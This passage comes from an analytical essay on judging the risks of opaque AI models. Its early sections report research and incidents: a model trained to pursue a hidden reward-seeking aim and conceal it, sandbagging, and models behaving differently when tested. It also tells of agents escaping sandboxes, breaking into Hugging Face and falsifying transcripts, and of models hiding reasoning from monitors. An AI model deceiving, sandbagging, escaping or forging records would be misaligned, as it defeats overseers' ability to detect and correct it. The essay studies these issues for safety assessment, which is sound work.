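Researchers can test whether such tools detect a dangerous fault by planting one in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with one of Anthropic's models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a second program, called a reward model, which scores its answers in place of people. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that this training had not covered, so it had apparently acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

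Four teams who did not know about the aim then investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it.

This is good evidence that auditors with full access can find a fault that ordinary conversation would miss. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the quirks that the model exploited. A fault that arose by accident might leave no such documents. The teams also had reason to think that something was wrong, whereas an assessor of a new model does not know whether there is anything to find. Three successes are also too few to show that the method is reliable, since a method that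 works only 37% of the time would succeed in three out of three attempts about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

In December 2025, UK AISI ran a harder test of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Only some of the models were sandbagging, so the auditors could raise false alarms as well as miss real cases. They could not reliably identify which models were sandbagging. Methods based on outputs alone failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined a model's internals seemed more promising but were not yet dependable.

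Developers have begun to use interpretability tools to test models before release. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, singles out Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal features linked to this recognition and ran the tests again, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A tester who could see only the model's outputs could not have made this comparison. The result depends on whether the researchers found all the relevant features, because a model that recognised the tests in some other way would have continued to behave well.

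### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is in ordinary language, so a person or another model can check it without special tools. People may therefore treat it as the explanation that is otherwise missing.

A model's account of how it reached an answer often doesn't match the process that produced it. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did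 so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes a model's reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, as long as someone reading it can tell that the model is about to do harm. The paper found that monitors that read the reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

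An incident in July 2026 shows the value and limits of this evidence. AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The blogger Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and never examined the main model's internals. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. METR, a research group that took part in the investigation, found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of those it checked. These changes were all small, but METR could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

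Written reasoning can also help an assessor come close to ruling out a hazard, which few other tools can do. Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without notes. If a model could not plan a certain kind of attack without writing the plan down, and its complete reasoning contained no such plan, an assessor could conclude that it had not planned that attack. The assessor would not need to understand the model's weights, but would need to know how much the model can do without writing.

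The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's tests of several properties that make models possible to monitor. Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the figure was about 6 minutes. These are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning sabotage, but an assessor can no longer assume that a model would write out a plan of moderate difficulty.

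UK AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment measured what models can do on request, not how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, the institute instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The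 monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

Developers have reported similar trends. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

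UK AISI had expected something like this. The institute interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, and concluded that much of today's oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes. A safety case that depends on written reasoning therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a fresh measurement for every new model.

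### Most problems by 2027

Tools that look inside a model could make up for this loss if they improve fast enough. In 2025 Amodei set out Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He imagined a checkup, like a brain scan, that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, and weaknesses attackers could exploit. Elsewhere in the same essay he was less confident about the date, and bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years.

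Two of the leading teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring their progress. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long reasoning and complicated environments.

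Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding out why particular incidents happened. It did so partly because models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. The change is therefore not an admission that the 2027 goal is out of reach. But monitoring and investigating particular kinds of misbehaviour is a narrower task than the general checkup Amodei described, and an assessor should not plan on having that checkup soon.

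The word "most" in Amodei's goal also raises a difficulty, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems from which to work out what share a tool detects. Researchers can measure the share for faults they have planted themselves. Suppose that a model has a probability p of containing a certain kind of fault, that an audit detects such a fault with probability d, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability of a fault is:

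p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the probability of a fault before the audit is 10% and the audit detects 90% of such faults, a clean result reduces that probability to about 1.1%. If the audit detects only 37%, the lowest plausible rate after three successes in three attempts, a clean result reduces it only to about 6.5%.

Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The formula suggests that a clean result would be more informative if researchers ran many audits on models with and without planted faults, until d and the rate of false alarms were well known. Those rates would apply to a new model only if its faults resembled the planted ones. Researchers can train a model to favor chocolate in recipes, but they have no collection of models that acquired a dangerous aim by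 accident and learned to hide it, so they cannot measure how often an audit would find such an aim.

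## How large could the harm be, and would failures happen together?

A fault that an audit misses does more damage the more people depend on the model. A fault in a program that checks scans at one clinic can hurt that clinic's patients, while a fault in a public chatbot can hurt people in many countries on the same day.

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the people and buildings it could reach, and the vulnerability is how easily it would harm them, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies the same division to AI. A program that looks for skin cancer is risky mainly because of the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A system that recommends videos does little harm with any one suggestion, but its exposure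 is enormous. A robot that keeps old people company has few users and rarely injures anyone, so the main concern is how vulnerable those users are.

People can reduce their exposure to a hazard without understanding it. Engineers can close a cracked bridge before they know why it cracked, and a developer can restrict a model to a few users without being able to interpret its weights. Zanotti and colleagues recommend starting with few users, but warn that some risks may appear only when a whole society uses a system.

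High exposure can turn a rare fault into a large risk. A doctor who gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 consultations and sees 5,000 patients a year does so about once every two years. A chatbot with the same failure rate that answers 100 million questions a day does so 10,000 times a day. Equally fallible doctors answering those 100 million questions would also give 10,000 dangerous answers on average, but they would be much less likely to all fail at the same time.

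### Ten thousand decisions

If 10,000 scans each have a 1% chance of being misread, the expected number of errors is 100, whether one model reads all the scans or 10,000 doctors read one each. In general, the expected number of errors is Np, where N is the number of decisions and p is the error rate.

How far the total strays from 100 depends on the correlation between errors, r. If r is 0, an error on one scan says nothing about the others. If r is 1, the scans are all right or all wrong together. Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions contributes r × p(1 − p). Adding these gives:

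variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance:

| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

If errors are independent, almost every batch of 10,000 scans contains between 70 and 130 errors. With a correlation of 1, 99 batches in 100 contain no errors and the other contains 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that ten batches out of eleven have no errors and the eleventh has 1,100. Other distributions are also possible, because the formula gives the spread of the totals, not the exact odds of a disaster.

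Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. With that correlation, two scans are both misread about once in 5,000 pairs instead of once in 10,000, a difference that a small test could easily miss.

A single model's errors on unrelated patients may be nearly independent on an ordinary day, but they become correlated when something changes for all the patients at once. One example is a new scanner that produces slightly darker images. Another is a faulty update, which changes the model for every patient overnight, whereas ten thousand doctors do not all change at once.

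Opacity does not cause this correlation, since every mower of a badly designed model has the same weak brake and every copy of an ordinary program has the same bugs. But an engineer can see that two pumps are in the same basement, while nobody can tell from a network's weights which changes would make all its decisions go wrong together. The assessor therefore has to guess r or wait until failures happen together to estimate it.

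### What an insurer has to hold in reserve

If each misread scan costs an insurer $10,000, the insurer should expect to pay $1 million per batch on average. If errors are independent, $1.3 million would almost always cover a batch. With a correlation of 1, the insurer would usually pay nothing, but would pay $100 million for one batch in 100 on average.

Insurers normally reduce such uncertainty by selling more policies. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 10% of the expected total to 1% at a million scans. With a correlation of 0.1, it would stay at about 315% no matter how many policies the insurer sold to users of the same model.

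*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, July 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk from their cover. By September, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) had proposed government measures to build an American market for AI insurance. Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market launch that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The chance that many AI systems fail together is a good reason for insurers to be cautious, but so is the lack of past claims from which to set a price.

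An insurer could try to diversify its risk by covering customers who use different models. Researchers at Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even then, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. Using different models gives less protection the more often those models make the same mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

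In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers that 349 language models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% of the time. For another 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, but accurate models tended to share them even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

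These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of r. They suggest that a second model is a poor check on the first. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A developer who uses a model to grade safety tests could miss failures for the same reason.

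Asking many models may not help either. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

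Copies of one model add still less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model. The variance formula also works here, with N as the number of copies that answer one question. It implies that ten copies are worth about as much as this many independent forecasters:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

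Adding more copies could never raise this above about 1.5.

Some measurements exaggerate what models have in common. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Flaws in a test can also make models seem to share errors, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traced some near-unanimous "errors" among 37 models to such flaws.

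Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more broadly, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that models which succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often fail together, even if they share no special flaw. When the researchers allowed for each question's difficulty, the unexplained correlation shrank sharply in data that Kim and colleagues had used, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' answers, so a flaw shared by every model makes a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, but it returned when they added other companies' models.

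A patient who wants a second opinion gets no help from a second model that fails on the same cases as the first, whether the two models share a flaw or the cases are simply hard. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a more varied set of models would help with a shared flaw but not with hard cases.

Shared judgements can also deprive people of a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Firms using the latest language models hired better people overall than firms using older ones, even though the latest models' mistakes were similar to one another's.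 Gains in accuracy can therefore outweigh a loss of variety.

### Backups that fail on the same input

AI has made it cheap to test Butler and Finelli's warning that programs put to a majority vote may share faults even if they were written separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. The 1986 programs failed together much more often than chance would predict.

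This time, AI agents wrote 48 versions of the program that passed an initial test. On a million further inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

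Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, because the other two members could outvote a program with an unusual fault. Voting could not correct a fault that two of the three programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit from voting. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped far more than using different programming languages or instructions.

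All these programs were ordinary, readable code, and human programmers had the same problem in 1986, so programs can fail together even when people can read their code. Because the code was readable, Ron and colleagues could find the mistake about circles, and an engineer could now correct it in every version. Nobody can reliably find and correct the mistake when two neural networks misread the same scans. A simpler device, such as a temperature switch, is therefore likely to be a better backup for a neural network than a second network.

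### A score that mistook cost for need

American health systems use commercial programs to find patients who need extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

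The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the Black share of the selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program's makers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, without using race as an input. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were even though it predicted costs correctly. A test of its cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs.

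Doctors decided which patients to enrol, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

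The program made this mistake in the same direction everywhere, so adding more hospitals would not have averaged it out. Buying a competitor's program might not have helped either, since programs in the industry usually predicted cost.

The fault did not come from opacity. Anyone who knew that the program predicted costs could have suspected it, but outsiders rarely see how commercial programs work, and Obermeyer and colleagues say this secrecy hinders studies like theirs. A neural network could learn an equally misleading stand-in during training without anyone choosing it, and full access to the network might not be enough to find it.

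### How long before someone stops it

The harm from a fault also depends on how long it lasts:

total harm = harm per day × days until someone stops it

Speed increases the amount of harm. A chatbot that gives 10,000 dangerous answers a day will give 40,000 while its developer spends four days investigating. This speed comes from running on computers, not from opacity.

Opacity can make a fault last longer, because a developer who cannot find it by inspection has to wait for its effects to show. But stopping a fault can be much easier than understanding it. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered people and withdrew it within days.

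Harm is harder to stop when systems depend on one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores an electricity market in which AI agents trade with each other. The agents might all react in the same way and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. A mistake in an electricity grid run by such agents could cause a widespread blackout. These scenarios help an assessor identify hazards but do not measure how likely those hazards are.

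Simple programs can cause similar trouble when they interact. Imagine two shops selling the same book, where one program sets its price 25% above the other shop's and the second sets its price 1% below the first's. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99 = 1.2375, so after 20 rounds a $20 book costs about $1,400. Neither program has malfunctioned, and anyone who read both rules could have predicted the result. If neural networks set the prices, the shops would have to run them together to find out what would happen. Opacity makes the feedback between the programs harder to foresee, though it doesn't cause it.

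Publishing a model's weights can make a fault impossible to correct in every copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or replace it for everyone. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and people can retrain their copies to remove safeguards.

A developer cannot recall a published model, even one that everyone understands. Opacity makes publication riskier because the developer has to decide before knowing all of the model's faults and abilities. If testers discover a year later that the model can help with a new kind of attack, the copies will still be in use. A developer who first offers the model only through its own servers can learn from that year of use and still switch the model off.

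## How should benefits be weighed against a risk that cannot be measured well?

Not using a model can also lead to deaths. If a hospital turns down a model that would have found tumours its doctors miss, some patients die who could have lived, although nobody will know which ones. Weighing the model's benefits against its risks is hard when the most serious risk comes from an undiscovered fault, because estimates of the probability of such a fault may differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

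### Rules for accepting a risk

Regulators of older technologies use several rules to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and each rule requires different knowledge:

| Rule | What an assessor needs to know |
|---|---|
| A fixed numerical limit | How likely the harm is, precisely enough to tell which side of the limit it falls on |
| As low as reasonably practicable | How much each extra safety measure would reduce the risk, and what it would cost |
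| At least as good as what it replaces | How safe the old system is, and how safe the new one is in the same conditions |
| Benefit against risk | How much good and harm the product does to a particular group of people |
| Marginal risk | What would happen without the system |

Fixed limits are common where one accident could kill many people. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American nuclear operators must show that the probability of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year. American aviation rules aim to keep failures of critical systems below one in a billion flight hours. The government sets the limit, and the company must prove that it complies. Testing alone cannot prove such low rates, so this kind of limit is hard to apply to a neural network.

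Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines fixed limits on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits, for reasons it gave in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may have to bear. Fixed limits can lead assessors to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A rule that only demanded the best available safety technology would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

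Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it usually asks for few further precautions. Between these limits, people may take the risk for the sake of the benefits if they keep it as low as reasonably practicable. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on this requirement, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

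"Reasonably practicable" has a legal meaning. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 judgment in which the Court of Appeal told a mine's owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it. The owner must adopt a safety measure unless that burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure whose burden slightly exceeds its benefit is still compulsory.

French railways have long applied the rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. People use the same rule when they compare driverless cars with human drivers. The rule requires comparable safety records for the two systems, but no knowledge of how either works. However, a model with the same average record as the doctors it replaces may have much worse bad years, because it can make many errors at once.

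Medicines regulators approve a drug if it does more good than harm to the patients who will take it. A drug that causes severe nausea may be acceptable for cancer and unacceptable for headaches. According to Behrens and Özcan, Denmark's regulator continues to collect reports of side effects after approval and can change its judgement as they arrive. Weighing good against harm in this way suits a model with one medical use. For a general-purpose model, an assessor would have to add up the good and harm from millions of unrelated uses, many of which affect people who never chose to use the model.

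Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If a language model explains how to make a poison already described in library books, it adds little risk. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that several policymakers and advisory bodies favour using marginal risk to compare models with published weights and models whose weights companies keep private. Testers can measure part of marginal risk by comparing how well people do the same task with and without the model.

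The result depends on what assessors compare each new model with. Suppose each model adds 10% to the risk that existed just before its release. Each increase looks minor, but after 20 releases the risk is 6.7 times as large (1.1²⁰). Assessors can catch this growth by comparing each model with a fixed starting point. If the existing risk is already intolerable, it remains so even when a new model adds little to it.

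### Fifty lives a year against a hidden fault

Suppose a group of hospitals is considering a neural network to screen 2 million patients a year for cancer. Trials suggest it would save 50 more lives a year than current practice. But the network could have a hidden fault that, for example, stops it recognising one kind of tumour after a routine change to the scanners. Nobody would notice for a year, and 2,000 patients would die as a result. The engineers can say only that the chance of this in any year is between 0.01% and 5%.

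If q is the yearly chance of the fault, the expected number of lives saved is:

50 − 2,000q

at q = 0.01%: 50 − 0.2 = 49.8 lives saved a year

at q = 5%: 50 − 100 = 50 lives lost a year

The benefit and the harm are equal when q is 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. This value is within the engineers' range, so the hospitals cannot decide from this calculation whether to use the tool.

An assessor could average the probabilities in the range, but the result depends on how he weights them. If he treats every probability between 0.01% and 5% as equally likely, the average is about 2.5%, and the tool does almost exactly as much harm as good. If he instead gives each tenfold step the same weight, so that the stretch from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the one from 0.1% to 1%, the average is about 0.8%, and the tool saves about 34 lives a year. He knows nothing about the tool that favours either assumption.

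HSE's limits do not settle the question either. The fault adds at most 1 in 20,000 to each person's yearly risk of death, averaged over 2 million patients (5% × 2,000 / 2 million), which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. But HSE also regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year, or 0.02%, and almost all of the engineers' range is above that. HSE based this limit on the industrial sites at Canvey Island and applies it directly only to major industrial installations, so the hospitals would have to decide whether a year of missed tumours is comparable to an explosion.

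Keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable is no easier. An extra safety measure that halved the chance of the fault would save one life every ten years at the bottom of the range and 50 lives every year at the top. HSE used a benchmark of £1 million for each death prevented in 2001, which would make the measure worth between £100,000 and £50 million a year. If it cost £5 million, it could be very good value or a gross waste of money.

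### Deciding without a probability

HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. A plausible account of how the harm could happen counts as a good reason, so the scanner example would probably qualify.

A strictly cautious hospital would compare the worst expected result of each option. Using the tool could cause a net 50 extra deaths a year, while refusing it would change nothing, so the hospital would refuse. HSE is usually less strict. It works out a credible bad scenario and requires controls that would be adequate if that scenario were true. For example, it may control a chemical that is only suspected of causing cancer as if it certainly did. The hospitals could likewise assume that the fault exists and have a doctor read every scan as well.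 Caution does not clearly favour refusal, since the 50 deaths a year that the tool would prevent are also serious harm, and much more certain.

Another approach is to choose the option that people would regret least. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the result of the best choice. In expected lives per year, it is:

| Choice | Regret if q is 0.01% | Regret if q is 5% | Largest regret |
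|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for everyone | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Do not use it | 49.8 | 0 | 49.8 |
| Use it for half the patients | 24.9 | 25 | 25 |

Refusing the tool beats using it for everyone by only a fifth of a life, which is too small a margin to decide the matter. If the engineers had put the top of their range at 4.9%, using it for everyone would have come out ahead. Using it for half the patients halves the largest regret, because half of them would get the better option whatever the truth turns out to be. This is a reasonable hedge, but making it permanent would leave the other half with the worse option.

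The hospitals could also begin with a limited trial. If they used the tool for 5% of patients, a fault would cause about 100 deaths instead of 2,000. However, up to 47 of the other patients could die that year when the tool could have saved them. A year without a fault would also be weak evidence that faults are rare, since even if the yearly chance of a fault were 5%, 19 in 20 such trials would finish without one. By the rule of three, the hospitals would need about 120 years without a fault to show that the yearly chance is below 2.5%.

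The trial could be much more useful for finding out how quickly the staff would notice a fault. Suppose doctors re-read a random sample of scans every week, and would therefore catch the fault within a month. If the deaths build up evenly over the year, the fault would cost about 167 lives, and the break-even probability would rise to:

50 / 167 ≈ 30%

This is far above the engineers' range. Any check that kept deaths from the fault below 1,000 would make the tool worth using even if the probability of the fault were 5%. The hospitals could test the check during the trial by planting scans with missed tumours and timing how long the doctors took to raise the alarm. They would then have good grounds for using the tool without knowing how likely the fault is.

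This approach works only if the damage builds up slowly and someone can stop it. It would not help if a model gave one user the missing step for starting an epidemic.

### Is a poor estimate better than none?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities in this way for the largest AI risks. They accept estimates that rest on a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or on an exact model, as in poker. Catastrophic AI risks have neither, so estimates of them are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The other figures in the calculation are just as doubtful. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when a government restricts AI, and a restriction might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. People also disagree about how to value some outcomes, such as human extinction or a loss of freedom.

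They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their examples include early-warning systems, compulsory accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Re-reading scans weekly is another such policy. It guards against the tool's worst case, and if the fault never occurs, the hospitals have lost only some of their doctors' time.

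Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, makes a related case against what he calls the false certainty of numbers. He draws on older disputes, including one in the 1990s over a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban and treated risk assessment as a purely scientific exercise, separate from social values. The appeal body also ruled against the ban, but held that an assessment could include factors that laboratory methods cannot measure, because people face risks "in human societies as they actually exist".

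Budish wants assessors of AI to keep the measurements and add other evidence, especially from the people a system will affect. In the screening example, a nurse might warn that tired doctors will stop reading the scans carefully once the tool has read them. That warning could matter more than a more precise estimate from the engineers. Budish admits that his approach sacrifices certainty, predictability, consistency and transparency. A company might not know in advance whether officials would call its product high-risk, and officials in two countries might classify it differently.

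People who defend numerical estimates often use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability can express how strongly someone believes something. They can reply that hospitals that decline to state a probability still make a judgement about it, but hide it. If the hospitals count every life equally, using the tool means acting as if the yearly chance of the fault were below 2.5%, and refusing it means acting as if the chance were higher. Patients cannot challenge that judgement unless someone writes it down.

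The reply is right that the hospitals cannot avoid a judgement, but we cannot always infer that judgement from their decision. They might think the fault unlikely and still refuse the tool, because they consider 2,000 deaths from a single fault worse than 2,000 unconnected deaths. If they count each death from the fault double, the break-even point falls to 1.25%. More data about the tool would not settle a disagreement about how to weigh those deaths.

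Both sides can use the break-even point because it is not an estimate of the risk. An assessor can publish it with the engineers' range, their reasons, and the value placed on each outcome, without claiming to know the true probability. For the screening tool, the range is based on some evidence, because hospitals have used similar software before and can count its failures. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere between almost zero and a half, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger, and a government would learn very little from a single average of those opinions.

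### Leslie's steps for choosing a black box

Leslie gives public bodies a procedure for deciding whether to use an opaque model at all. The team starts with the intended use, since a model that sorts patients in an emergency department needs more explanation than one that sorts licence applications. It also measures how accurate and how readable the existing system is. Next, it looks for a readable method that suits the data, such as a decision tree or a regression. If none is good enough, it may consider a black box, on two conditions:

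- The team has thought through the possible impacts and risks in advance, and concluded that this particular use justifies the model.
- Additional tools can explain the model's outputs well enough to reduce the risks to a reasonable level.

Finally, the team writes a plan for explaining the outputs to users and to the people they affect, with deadlines and a list of who is responsible for what.

The screening tool would easily reach the second condition. The hospitals know how well their doctors do now, and Leslie accepts that the best methods for images are likely to be opaque. Explaining the tool's predictions is harder. Leslie warns that LIME's explanation of a prediction can change greatly after a small change in what counts as "near" the original input. Even with a good explanation of today's scan, a doctor would not know whether the network will fail after next month's scanner update.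 Explanation tools may help a patient understand or question her result, but the hospitals need other protection against a hidden fault.

The procedure's main strength is that it requires the team to try a readable model first and to compare any black box with a real alternative. It does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so the team still needs an acceptance criterion. It also depends on the team knowing what the model is for, and teams often do not know this for a general-purpose model.

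### What does opacity buy?

The case for trying a readable model first depends on how much less accurate it is than a black-box model. Rudin thinks it is often just as accurate on structured data, because such data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS and the pneumonia model whose curves doctors could edit both fit this pattern.

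Existing practice also suggests that black-box models often bring little extra benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to list about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures, such as whether a child will be maltreated. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, since some organisations may avoid complex models out of habit or caution. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason to avoid them, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

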